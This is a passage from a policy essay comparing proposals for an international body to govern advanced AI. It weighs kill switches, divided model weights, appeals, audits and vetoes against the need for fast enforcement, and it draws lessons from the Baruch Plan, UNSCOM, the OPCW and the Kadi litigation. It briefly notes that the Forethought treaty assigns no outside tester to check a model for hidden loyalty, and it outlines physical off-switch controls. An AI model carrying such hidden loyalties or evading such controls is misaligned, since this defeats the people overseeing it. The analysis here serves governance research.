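The treaty has stronger safeguards on the governing body's own use of AI than MAGIC or either MIRI draft. The members would set constraints on the document that defines how the AI should behave, and the treaty gives the example of barring loyalty to any single country or person. With that constraint, a president who wanted a personally loyal system would have to break the project's rules instead of quietly writing new ones. But the treaty doesn't assign anyone outside the project to test the finished model for hidden loyalty, which Forethought's work on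 coups treats as a serious danger.

The arrangement would also be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The deadline would give them a chance to correct mistakes. An expert committee could decide when AGI had arrived, though the treaty doesn't specify who would appoint it. Five years may be too long, because the project would continue from AGI to superintelligence, and a country that gained control of a superintelligence before the deadline would have little need to bargain.

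### Dividing control of the machines

Forethought's proposal also includes two physical safeguards, mainly in case the United States tries to take over the project after it has built AGI. The draft treaty includes neither these safeguards nor the founders' consent rule.

One safeguard is to encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, if this proves technically feasible, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Cryptographers already know how to divide a key in this way. One method encodes the key in a polynomial of degree five and gives each of the nine founders one point on its curve. Any six points determine the polynomial and reveal the key, but five points are consistent with every possible key, so a government that stole the encrypted file could not decrypt it even with four allies among the founders.

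This protects a model in storage better than a model in use. The project's computers generally have to decrypt the model to run it, and half of those computers would be in the United States. A government that seized a data centre while the model was running might be able to copy it.

The other safeguard, a kill switch in each data centre, covers that case. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to it, so if American troops occupied the buildings, the Japanese prime minister could turn off the machines. That would work only if the troops couldn't disable the switch first, so the engineers would have to make it very hard to remove.

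### A plan designed around capture of the body

Another proposal from 2026 treats capture of the governing body as a central problem. An international organisation would hold most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure sites and develop AI there. The design borrows from the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, whose strong executive could act quickly. Member states would appoint the organisation's leaders for fixed terms. National governments would constrain the executive, designated national authorities would monitor its operations continuously, and a parliament could dismiss it.

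The organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and improving defences against cyberattacks. A large enough minority of member states could pause AI development even if the organisation objected. More severe punishments would need more votes, so cutting a country off from most of its computing power would require broader support than restricting its access to the best models.

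The most original check is a set of remote off-switches that a minority of members could use together. The proposal suggests requiring about 30 percent of members, though the figure could be higher. This would prevent a majority from protecting a dangerous project or one hostile government from shutting down everyone else. Forethought would apparently let any one of nine leaders use the kill switch. Under Plan A, either the United States or China could halt the chips.

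An example with invented numbers shows how much the rule matters. Suppose each country with access to a switch has a 5 percent chance each year of wanting to misuse it. Suppose too that when one of these countries seizes control of the AI, each of the others has a 50 percent chance of noticing and responding in time. With nine members, 30 percent means three countries.

| Who can use the switch | Wrongful shutdown in a given year | Chance of stopping a real seizure |
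|---|---|---|
| Either of two countries | 10% | 50% |
| Any one of nine | 37% | 99.6% |
| Any three of nine acting together | 1% | 86% |

In this example, requiring three countries nearly eliminates wrongful shutdowns while reducing protection only modestly. The calculation assumes that countries decide independently, but allies often act together, which makes both wrongful shutdowns and failures to respond more likely under the three-country rule. The results also depend on the number of members. The proposal suggests that a first coalition could consist of just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. If a group that small adopted the 30 percent rule, Luxembourg could turn off the computers on its own.

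The proposal's last resort is force. If someone captured the organisation, a state with suitable weapons could destroy its data centres, which would be in remote areas to limit casualties. This check doesn't depend on the organisation's cooperation, but only a few military powers could use it. They could also threaten to use it whenever they disliked one of the organisation's decisions.

The published summary of the proposal describes no tribunal. This is surprising, because the Coal and Steel Community had a Court of Justice in which governments and companies could challenge the executive's decisions. The proposal copies the parts of the Community that let governments and a parliament restrain the executive, but leaves out the court, which would let an AI laboratory challenge the executive as a steel company could.

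### Which texts neglect abuse

The table gives each text's most useful check and its most serious gap.

| Text | Would the body build advanced AI? | Most useful check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | It would research it | Members can leave on six months' notice | The agency decides when it is ready to build |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Yes | A monitoring agency with undefined powers | No rules on votes, dismissal or appeals |
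| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | Yes, in a joint laboratory | Legitimate decision-making as a stated aim | Details left to later protocols |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No | No laboratory is exempt from the rules | No appeal against a safety finding |
| MIRI, September 2025 | No | All members elect most of the council | No independent appeal or outside audit |
| MIRI, November 2025 | No | The United States or China can veto decisions | Nobody else can overrule the two |
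| Forethought | Yes | Major decisions need six of nine founders | The draft treaty omits this rule |
| Off-switch proposal, 2026 | Yes | About 30 percent of members can halt the machines | No tribunal |
| Plan A | No, companies would | Regulators publish the evidence for research bans | Two countries can halt everyone's chips |

The two 2023 texts neglect abuse by the governing body most. Miotti's treaty gives its agency important powers but sets no rules on who runs it. The MAGIC proposal is worse, because it would create the most dangerous kind of body and answers almost none of the five questions. Its 2026 successors, Forethought's proposal and the off-switch proposal, do address such abuse. Both start from the possibility that the people in control will abuse the AI, and both offer checks that could stop a powerful government.

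The plans are most complete on who can overrule the body, although they usually give that power to governments, and often to the strongest ones. Fewer of them cover who can dismiss its head. MIRI's drafts and the off-switch proposal do, but Miotti's treaty, the MAGIC proposal and Forethought's draft treaty don't. Outside audits are rarer still. The off-switch proposal comes closest by providing for continuous oversight by national authorities, but those authorities belong to the same governments that appoint the organisation's leaders.

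Forethought's treaty also shows how easily checks can be lost in drafting, before any government has tried to weaken them. The proposal includes the founders' consent rule, the divided weights and the kill switches, but the treaty meant to put it into effect omits all three. A critic could reasonably conclude that Forethought neglected the danger, or that it didn't, depending on which document they read.

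Recourse for outsiders has improved least. The two 2026 proposals protect member states from one another far better than MAGIC would. But if the body wrongly shut down a laboratory's computers, the laboratory could not take its case to an independent judge under either proposal, Miotti's treaty or the MIRI drafts.

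## The reply that strong safeguards would make the regime unenforceable

Drafters may have a reason for not giving a wrongly accused laboratory access to a judge. A fishing treaty can survive a few violators who win delays in court, but a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so a single successful violation could be fatal. A violator who already had the chips could move fast, and every veto, appeal or disclosure would give that violator time to finish or information about how to hide.

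In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher gives the reason for treating every violation as serious. He compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Inspectors couldn't tell in advance which violations they could safely tolerate.

Few supporters of the blueprints argue that checks on the governing body would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues come close in places. They favour a small council for its speed, and they write that their design lets the technical body decide quickly. Because digital technology moves fast, they give an accused state five days to answer questions, rather than the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten. They hope the process will be quick enough that states will wait for a ruling before using force. But the deadlines apply only to the accused state, so the council can take as long as it likes to rule.

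None of these passages contains the claim that an appeal or an audit would make the agreement unenforceable. The closest is a suggestion by Scher and colleagues that the division policing AI research might borrow the "third party rule" on secrecy from intelligence agencies. An agency that receives a secret under this rule can't pass it on, potentially even to an oversight body, without permission from the agency that supplied it. The rule protects spies and informants, but it could also keep evidence from anyone trying to check the division's work.

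The campaign group ControlAI is more direct, though its subject is nuclear weapons. Its *Cold War to Code War* praises a 1946 American plan and argues that removing the UN Security Council veto on atomic matters would have allowed swift and effective punishment.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

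Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto punishment. Baruch did not want the veto to protect a country that broke the agreement. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that "the bomb does not wait upon debate" and that "to delay may be to die." He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb in 12 months, or perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

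That estimate supports only part of what Baruch's language suggests. It gives him a strong case against the veto but a weak one against review, because a veto could protect a violator permanently, while a court that had to rule within 30 days would take up only about one of the 12 months. Baruch wanted penalties for anyone who wilfully interfered with the Authority's work, but he proposed no court or other way to complain about the Authority, and he left its "limitations" to a later charter.

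The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes his plan, which would have destroyed all atomic bombs within three months, left punishment to each country's own laws and kept the veto. *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a March 1947 newspaper report on Papers Past, describes the fear behind the Soviet position. Gromyko expected a majority in the control body to make one-sided decisions, and did not believe the Soviet Union could count on its goodwill. He also refused to let the body interfere in a country's economic life.

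The Commission's vote on 31 December 1946 had given him some evidence. Ten of its twelve members approved the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. President Truman called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". The Soviet government probably saw it more as a sign of how the Authority would vote.

The order of the steps also favoured the United States. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, after which the Americans could abandon the plan and keep their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, then US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. He objected that it would have to show both immediately under the plan.

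Zaidi and Dafoe think the formal veto was probably worthless strategically, so abolishing it would have gained the United States little. They argue that the only real sanction after a breakdown would have been the threat of war, which needs no vote at the United Nations. Time reported that delegates privately called Baruch's clause abolishing the veto "unrealistic". According to a history published by the US Department of Energy's OSTI, American officials disagreed about the clause but never considered concessions on the rest of the plan.

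Keeping the veto would probably not have saved the agreement either. Stalin was close to having his own bomb and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty or a plan that might lock in the American lead. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. But the American demand to give up the veto did give the Soviet Union a respectable reason to refuse.

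### How much a violator could do during an appeal

Speed matters more for AI than it did for atomic bombs under the Baruch Plan. The table assumes that each hidden H100 chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, about half its peak rate. MIRI's drafts prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | FLOP in 5 days | FLOP in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
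| 100 | 116 days | 4.3 × 10^22 | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4.3 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4.3 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

In 30 days, 10,000 chips could perform 26 times as much computation as MIRI's limit allows. Letting them run during a 30-day appeal would be reckless. But they would pass the limit in 28 hours, and MIRI's November draft gives an accused state 36 hours just to acknowledge a complaint. Short deadlines alone can't stop a violator of this size, so someone also has to switch off the chips.

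Smaller clusters are slower but easier to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A cluster of 100 chips would need almost four months to reach the limit, so a month's delay would matter much less.

A developer that passed the limit would also still be far from building superintelligence. The Chinese company DeepSeek has already released a model, DeepSeek-R1, that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the largest run in the table uses six to seven times as much. The danger would grow if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, because after four years the same month of computation would achieve 81 times as much. A review procedure that is safe when a halt begins might therefore be too slow later.

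All these figures assume that the chips keep running. Suspensive review delays the contested order until the reviewer decides, so a violator can keep training in the meantime. If the chips stay off during the review, a violator gains no training time by appealing. The argument about speed is therefore a good reason to reject suspensive review for large clusters, but not to refuse review altogether.

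Switching off the chips hurts an innocent owner. An H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025. If it lasts four years, its owner loses about $650 of its value for each month it is idle. Renting replacement computing power would cost more. At an assumed price of $2 to $3 per chip per hour, 30 days would cost $144,000 to $216,000 for 100 chips and $14 million to $22 million for 10,000. That could ruin a small laboratory, but a coalition led by the United States and China could easily pay it.

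The order need not always stop everything. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Scher suggests limiting the connections between small groups of chips, so that a company could still serve its customers but couldn't efficiently train a large model. The technique is at an early stage, and better methods of training over slow connections could defeat it. It would also help a weather bureau little, because weather simulations need fast connections too. The governing body could lend the bureau monitored computers elsewhere or hear its case first.

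### Vetoes, courts and compensation

A veto can damage enforcement more than any other safeguard because it can protect a violator permanently. Yet it is the main check in MIRI's November draft, which would let either the United States or China permanently block inspections of its own data centres. Baruch objected to this kind of protection. Anyone who accepts such a veto can hardly object that a 30-day hearing, with the chips switched off during it, would be too slow.

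A veto would do less harm if it applied only to new restrictions. Members could then stop the body from expanding its powers but couldn't block investigations of themselves. A large majority of a wider council could also have the right to call off an abusive inspection. The host state already has 24 hours to open the site, so the council could vote during that time without delaying the inspection.

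Courts need different rules for inspections and shutdowns. A violator who could delay an inspection by going to court might delete records or copy a finished model onto a few disks, so the inspection should go ahead and the court should hear complaints afterwards. If the inspectors took something they had no right to take, the court could order them to destroy it and forbid the body to use it. Delaying a shutdown carries less of this risk because the hardware would be much harder to move. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, and MIRI's draft lets officials watch the site and search vehicles that leave it.

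The main risk with shutdowns is that judges mistakenly let a guilty developer restart. They can reduce that risk by keeping the chips monitored after ruling in the developer's favour. A violator might also sue just to find out how the inspectors caught it. Judges could examine intelligence reports in private and let a lawyer with security clearance argue for the accused. This protects sources but is somewhat less fair, because the accused can't directly answer evidence they never see.

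Compensating owners after a wrongful shutdown would not delay enforcement. Suppose the body wrongly shut down ten clusters of 100 chips in a year, each for 30 days. At $3 per chip per hour, it would owe the owners about $2.2 million. A fixed hourly rate would also spare companies from revealing their business plans to prove a loss.

Defenders could reasonably worry that compensation claims for wrongful shutdowns would make inspectors timid. To prevent this, the body should pay compensation from its general budget, and inspectors should be personally liable only for deliberate misconduct. Under the November draft, the members of the Executive Council fund that budget, so the United States and China would pay for wrongful shutdowns that either could have vetoed. This would give both a reason to look at the evidence. But money couldn't make up for a missed storm warning, so compensation can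 only supplement a quick hearing.

### Audits, delayed publication and whistleblowers

These safeguards take little time away from enforcement, but they can expose secrets. An outside auditor would be one more person who could leak a company's code or the name of an informant. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this problem in arms control, where monitoring open enough to reassure one country may reveal too much about the other. Stalin refused to have foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union for this reason.

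Under MIRI's November draft, a dozen auditors with security clearance would add little risk, because the technical body already gives everything it knows to the American and Chinese governments. The auditors could also examine only closed cases. If the body handled 200 cases in a year and abused its power in ten of them, auditors who examined 20 cases at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the ten.

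The third party rule would undermine such an audit, since the agency that supplied the evidence could refuse to let the auditors see it. A treaty could guarantee auditors access to any evidence the body used to justify an order. Some intelligence agencies would then share fewer tips, which would weaken enforcement.

Delayed publication suits information that stops being sensitive. The location of a suspected data centre is no longer sensitive after inspectors have searched it, but the method they used to find it may still be. A description of an algorithm that makes training far cheaper might never be safe to publish. The body could, for example, release its orders, votes and general reasons after 90 days but withhold such details. Scher and colleagues themselves point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes regular, detailed reports despite its duty of confidentiality.

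The delay makes publication a weaker check. A small company that was wrongly shut down might be bankrupt before the public learned of it. Over several years, outsiders could still notice that the body closed laboratories in some countries much more readily than in others.

Of all these safeguards, protection for whistleblowers inside the body hinders enforcement the least, and it can directly help. MIRI's drafts rely on informants to reveal hidden chips. An employee who reports that an inspector took a bribe to overlook a data centre exposes both the inspector's abuse and the data centre's violation. Staff might leak secrets and then claim protection. A treaty could limit this by protecting reports to the auditors or the court, and reports to the press only if both had failed to act. A complaint should start an inquiry without suspending any of the body's work, because otherwise a hostile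 government could plant an employee to block inspections with false accusations.

### Narrow mandates

The enforceability argument is stronger against narrow mandates. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2. That one invention equalled nearly two years of ordinary progress, and the next such invention might come with little warning. A body that could enforce only a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would then have to allow models more capable than the limit was meant to permit. A ban that covered only machine learning would also encourage researchers to look for other routes to superintelligence.

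A mandate can allow such changes and still restrict the body's discretion. It might let the body lower the training limit by up to a factor of three each year if it published its evidence. A larger cut could take effect immediately but lapse after 30 days unless someone outside the body approved it. The body could then respond to another advance like the transformer as quickly as it could without these restrictions.

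The purpose of the mandate can stay narrow even when its numbers change. A treaty could allow the body to consider only whether a system might contribute to superintelligence, and forbid it to consider jobs, trade or political speech. This restriction would hardly slow the body down or reduce its secrecy. It would make some decisions less certain because lawyers would argue about the boundary, but the chips could stay off while they argued.

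### Military force

Under both MIRI drafts, the council reviews a Protective Action only after a state has taken it, although later review can't undo an air strike. A hearing beforehand would give a guilty target more time to use its chips. In 48 hours, 10,000 chips could perform 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds MIRI's limit.

Less destructive measures could stop the chips while the hearing took place. Ten thousand H100s draw about seven megawatts, so cutting the site's power line might be enough if it had no generators. Sabotage is another possibility. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges without an air strike. These measures can still harm innocent people, but engineers can usually repair the damage to equipment. A panel could approve them quickly and require stronger evidence before approving a bombing.

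Defenders might reply that no delay is acceptable when extinction is possible. Suppose that waiting 48 hours for a hearing adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. Suppose also that one planned strike in ten is mistaken, and that a mistaken strike kills 50 people. Striking at once then causes only five expected deaths from mistakes, so the hearing looks indefensible. But this reasoning would also justify bombing on very faint suspicion, and it leaves out the chance that a mistaken strike starts a war.

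If the target has nuclear weapons, that chance could easily be the largest factor. Suppose a mistaken strike has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a war that kills a billion people. Mistakes would then cause 100,000 expected deaths per planned strike. A hearing that caught half of them would save 50,000 lives, about six times as many as the delay would cause to be lost. All these probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the example shows that fear of catastrophe can be a reason to hold a hearing as well as a reason to attack immediately. It also shows that small countries with no nuclear weapons or powerful allies most need a formal rule. Attacking them poses little risk of escalation, so an attacker has less reason to check the evidence.

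Scher and colleagues rightly say that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it believes its security requires. But a treaty could make a reckless attack riskier for the attacker by limiting the drafts' protection from retaliation to attacks that an independent panel approved in advance or, in a true emergency, within a few days afterward. This would give a government reason to wait when its evidence was weak, without stopping it from acting at once on strong evidence.

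### Whether states would join a regime they can't restrain

Some checks may make enforcement easier by persuading states to join. One reader of MIRI's draft asked what superpower would hand over power it could never take back. A member of the drafting team replied that the agreement assumes some leaders already fear superintelligence, and that countries outside it would lose access to AI chips or risk having the coalition disrupt their AI work. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also argues that an agreement could work without every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter development elsewhere.

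This pressure might bring in countries that need chips, but not the United States or China, since they would be the ones applying it. It would also get a country to sign more easily than it would get it to help. Scher hopes to find small data centres partly because people usually obey the law and so will report their chips. A government that resented the treaty could search slowly and prosecute nobody.

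Losing the willing help of local authorities could delay enforcement much more than an appeal would. Suppose inspectors have a 20 percent chance each month of finding a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips with that help, and a 5 percent chance without it. On average the search would take five months with help and 20 months without it. In the extra 15 months the cluster could perform about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, 90 times as much as during a five-day hearing. These odds are made up, but a short hearing would be the greater danger only if willing help were nearly useless to inspectors.

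A member state might also leave. MIRI's November draft gives a departing state 12 months to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. If it refused, the coalition could either use force or let it keep them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. A right of appeal might persuade a government to stay if its main complaint was unfair treatment, though it wouldn't stop one determined to build superintelligence from leaving.

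Giving a regime less power is another way to make it more acceptable. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws this lesson from the Baruch Plan and suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. MIRI's November draft moves somewhat in this direction by relying on national inspectors and intelligence services. But partial enforcement leaves gaps, and people who think one violation could kill everyone will find those gaps harder to accept than a safeguard such as a hearing.

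Scher and colleagues accept that great powers won't join a regime they can't restrain. They write that the strategic interests of the United States and China "must be accommodated", and they give each country a veto that could shield a violator indefinitely. Compared with that veto, a hearing for a Brazilian laboratory whose chips are already switched off would weaken enforcement very little.

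## What the record of existing international bodies shows

The arguments for and against hearings have so far relied on invented probabilities. Existing international bodies offer some evidence of how such organisations go wrong and whether the rules that restrain them make them less effective. The evidence is thin because few bodies have held inspection powers like those in MIRI's drafts, and because outsiders learn only about the abuses that somebody exposes.

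### Recourse in 128 arms-control agreements

At an AI safety hackathon in 2026, a small team coded 128 arms-control agreements from a database at Uppsala University. For each agreement, it recorded access (the authority to see and inspect), burden (the weight of reporting and compliance duties) and recourse. Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both. Agreements between two countries had the strongest inspections and the heaviest duties. Agreements among many countries gave members more opportunity to consult each other but weaker powers to inspect.

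The complaint that AI blueprints ignore who may contest a finding rests on this evidence, which warrants some caution. The teams had 48 hours to finish their reports. Coding a treaty's text shows whether a mechanism exists, but not how often inspectors misused their powers or whether anyone used a right of appeal.

The choice of agreements may also explain part of the pattern. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that nearly 40 percent of the same 128 agreements, which date from 1817 to 2021, have no oversight. An agreement without inspectors or reporting duties scores low on both access and burden, so about 50 such agreements would make the two measures rise together whatever the other treaties contained. These agreements also produce no findings to contest. A better test would compare only treaties with inspectors, to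 see whether the more intrusive ones offer better appeals.

It also matters who does the inspecting. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from the same database. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In agreements among more countries, they did so under 53 percent of the mechanisms, and international bodies did the inspecting under the rest.

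International bodies ran only 21 percent of all the mechanisms, but they ran nine of the 13 that dealt with challenges, where one party suspects another of cheating. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, since a suspected country has more reason to admit a neutral inspector than one who works for its accuser. MIRI's November draft resembles an agreement between two countries in using American and Chinese inspectors, although most of its members would be other countries.

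### American intelligence and the UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and eliminate Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq hid what it could, and UNSCOM depended on experts and equipment that governments lent it.

In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that the United States had received intelligence from the inspectors' work, which they called a byproduct of the mission (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* says that the United States had installed equipment, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services. The United States reportedly gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepted material that concerned banned weapons and kept the rest. According to press reports, the information helped Washington choose targets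 for its air strikes in December 1998.

Two months later, the *Washington Post* article *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman 1999) reported a separate operation, in which American agents had worked inside the UN teams for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. According to the account that Springer summarises in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, they also hid antennas in the equipment to pick up microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with banned weapons.

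The Clinton administration admitted the first operation and defended it as help that UN resolutions had called for. The evidence for the second comes from government employees and classified documents that the *Post* cited. CBS News reported in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* that a White House spokesman acknowledged intelligence gathering but would not discuss whether it had been hidden from UNSCOM.

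Leaks and newspapers exposed the antennas, which no check inside UNSCOM had caught. UNSCOM chairman Richard Butler, his predecessor and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing about them. *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Gellman, 1999) reports that even Annan's earlier suspicions drew partly on classified American information that reached him through intermediaries.

The spying damaged enforcement, but it's hard to say how much. According to Arms Control Today, the reports of January and February 1999 might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. But Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October. Accusations of American interference were circulating by then and may have helped Iraq justify the bans. International inspectors did not return until November 2002.

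The remedy a UN panel proposed in March 1999 is better evidence on whether checks weaken enforcement. The panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, and also wanted future inspections to be, "if anything, more intrusive" than before. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so people who knew the practical difficulties saw no conflict between stricter rules for inspectors and tougher inspections.

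MIRI's November draft would give the American and Chinese governments everything the technical body learned, so much of the intelligence sharing that embarrassed UNSCOM would be lawful under it.

### The removal of the chemical weapons agency's head

José Bustani was the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its member states renewed his appointment by acclamation in May 2000. In February 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked him to resign. It accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale.

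According to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, the United States first put a no-confidence motion to the OPCW's Executive Council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained, leaving it short of the required two-thirds of all members. The United States then called for a special session of the conference of member states, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions.

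Bustani sued at the tribunal, a court at the International Labour Organization that hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that its head was not a staff member and that the dismissal was a political decision that no tribunal could review. The judges rejected both arguments. They held that members could not dismiss a Director-General at their "unfettered discretion", because that would expose officials to political pressure. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent and impartial body.

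In July 2003 the tribunal set the dismissal aside. Bustani had not asked for his job back. The tribunal awarded him his lost pay up to May 2005, when his term would have ended, and 50,000 of the one million euros he had sought for moral injury.

The judgment establishes that the dismissal was unlawful and that the conference acted at the "insistent request" of the United States. It does not settle whether Bustani managed the agency badly. The judges also did not rule on his claim that the conference had misused its authority because the United States threatened to withhold its contributions.

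The treatment of abstentions explains how the dismissal succeeded. The council's rule counted all its members, so abstentions helped Bustani. The conference counted only yes and no votes, so the 48 states that voted to dismiss him made up 87 percent of the count, although they were fewer than half of the 98 that took part. MIRI's September draft leaves open which of these rules its council would use to remove a Director-General, and Bustani's case shows that the choice can decide the outcome.

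The lawsuit cost the OPCW some money but did not delay its inspections, since it concerned one person's contract. A stronger remedy might have disrupted the agency more. If the judges had kept Bustani in office during the case, the agency would have had a leader whom one of its main funders refused to accept. But compensating an official afterward protects his income much better than it protects the agency's independence. Having to pay three years' salary may not deter a government that wants a Director-General gone, especially if the agency pays it.

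### Kadi and the UN's terrorist list

Among existing regimes, UN sanctions on suspected terrorists are the closest parallel to what a wrongly accused laboratory would face. In October 2001 a Security Council committee added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people associated with al-Qaeda. Every UN member then had to freeze his assets. The committee did not show him its evidence, and the UN had no court or panel to hear his complaint.

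Kadi sued the European Union, which had frozen his assets in Europe. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU had violated his right to be heard and his right to effective review by a court. The court annulled the European freeze, though it could not remove him from the UN's list. It kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure before he could move his money.

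The EU gave Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won, first in 2010 and then on final appeal in 2013. The UN committee had already taken him off its list in October 2012. The courts found that the EU had not backed its allegations with adequate evidence, but they did not declare him innocent.

The litigation added to pressure on the Security Council to change its procedure. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. Since 2011, when the Ombudsperson recommends removing someone, that person comes off the list after 60 days unless the committee agrees unanimously to keep the name or one of its members refers the case to the full Security Council. Previously, a single objection in the committee could keep someone on the list. The new procedure covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, not other UN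 sanctions.

The 2008 judgment did little harm to enforcement. It annulled the freeze for Kadi and one foundation and left the rest of the list in place. Kadi's assets stayed frozen during the proceedings, so a guilty person could not have used the same lawsuit to gain time.

Kadi won because the EU's courts had authority over the institutions that carried out the UN's decision. A laboratory in Brazil might win a similar case against the Brazilian government. But under MIRI's November draft, Brazil would have to choose between disobeying its own court and breaking the agreement, which the United States and China could punish. An appeals process within the coalition would avoid that conflict.

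### Iran's accusations against the nuclear agency

Other accusations have never had an independent ruling. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had breached its obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Iranian officials accused the agency of passing secrets to Israel and its Director-General, Rafael Grossi, of preparing the way for the attack. Grossi replied that the agency's report gave no basis for military action. Iran has not proved that the agency passed secrets to Israel, so this is not an established case of abuse.

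The agency does have checks. Its board has 35 members, 13 pre-selected for their nuclear capability and 22 elected, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). No country has a veto, which makes the board much more like the council in MIRI's September draft than the two-member council in the November draft. Iran can also take many disputes with the agency to arbitrators. But the standard safeguards agreement excludes the most important kind, a dispute over the board's finding that it cannot verify that a country has not diverted nuclear material.

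Iran suspended cooperation in early July, and the inspectors left. The bombing gave Iran a strong reason to do so even without the accusations. Still, the agency had no neutral judge who could have cleared it. An appeals panel, usually thought of as protection for the accused, can also protect honest inspectors.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an analysis of strains in AI governance, rates the IAEA's legitimacy as adequate because states consented to its powers by treaty. But it finds that this legitimacy weakens when great powers dominate the political process that uses the agency's findings. A fair inspection can therefore lead to unfair punishment, which an appeal against the inspectors' findings would not fix.

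### How long correction took

Correction is often slow. In February 2026, the tribunal that heard Bustani's case ordered the World Trade Organization (WTO) to compensate two former deputy heads whose contracts had ended in 2021 (Kanth 2026, *Trade*).

| Event | Correction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Antennas hidden in UNSCOM's equipment, 1996 | Exposure in the press, March 1999 | About 3 years |
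| Dismissal of the OPCW's head, April 2002 | Tribunal judgment, July 2003 | 15 months |
| Listing of Kadi, October 2001 | Removal from the UN's list, October 2012 | 11 years |
| Dismissal of two WTO deputy heads, 2021 | Tribunal order, February 2026 | About 5 years |

A laboratory with its chips switched off could not wait that long. Bustani's case took almost exactly a year from complaint to judgment. Renting replacements for 100 idle H100s for a year, at $2 to $3 per chip per hour, would cost between $1.8 million and $2.6 million, more than half of what the chips cost to buy. Over 11 years, the idle chips would lose nearly all their value.

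International judges can work faster when the rules require it. Under the law of the sea, a country whose ship has been detained abroad can, in certain cases, ask the tribunal in Hamburg to order its release in return for a bond. In the first such case, the tribunal received an application on 13 November 1997 for the *Saiga*, an oil tanker that Guinea had seized, and ordered its release three weeks later, on 4 December. Guinea did not release the ship until the end of February 1998. A hearing for a laboratory within 30 days is therefore realistic, but only if the treaty sets the deadline and someone can make the governing body obey the ruling. Automatic compensation from the thirty-first day would give the body a reason to meet the deadline.

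### Whether oversight can come later

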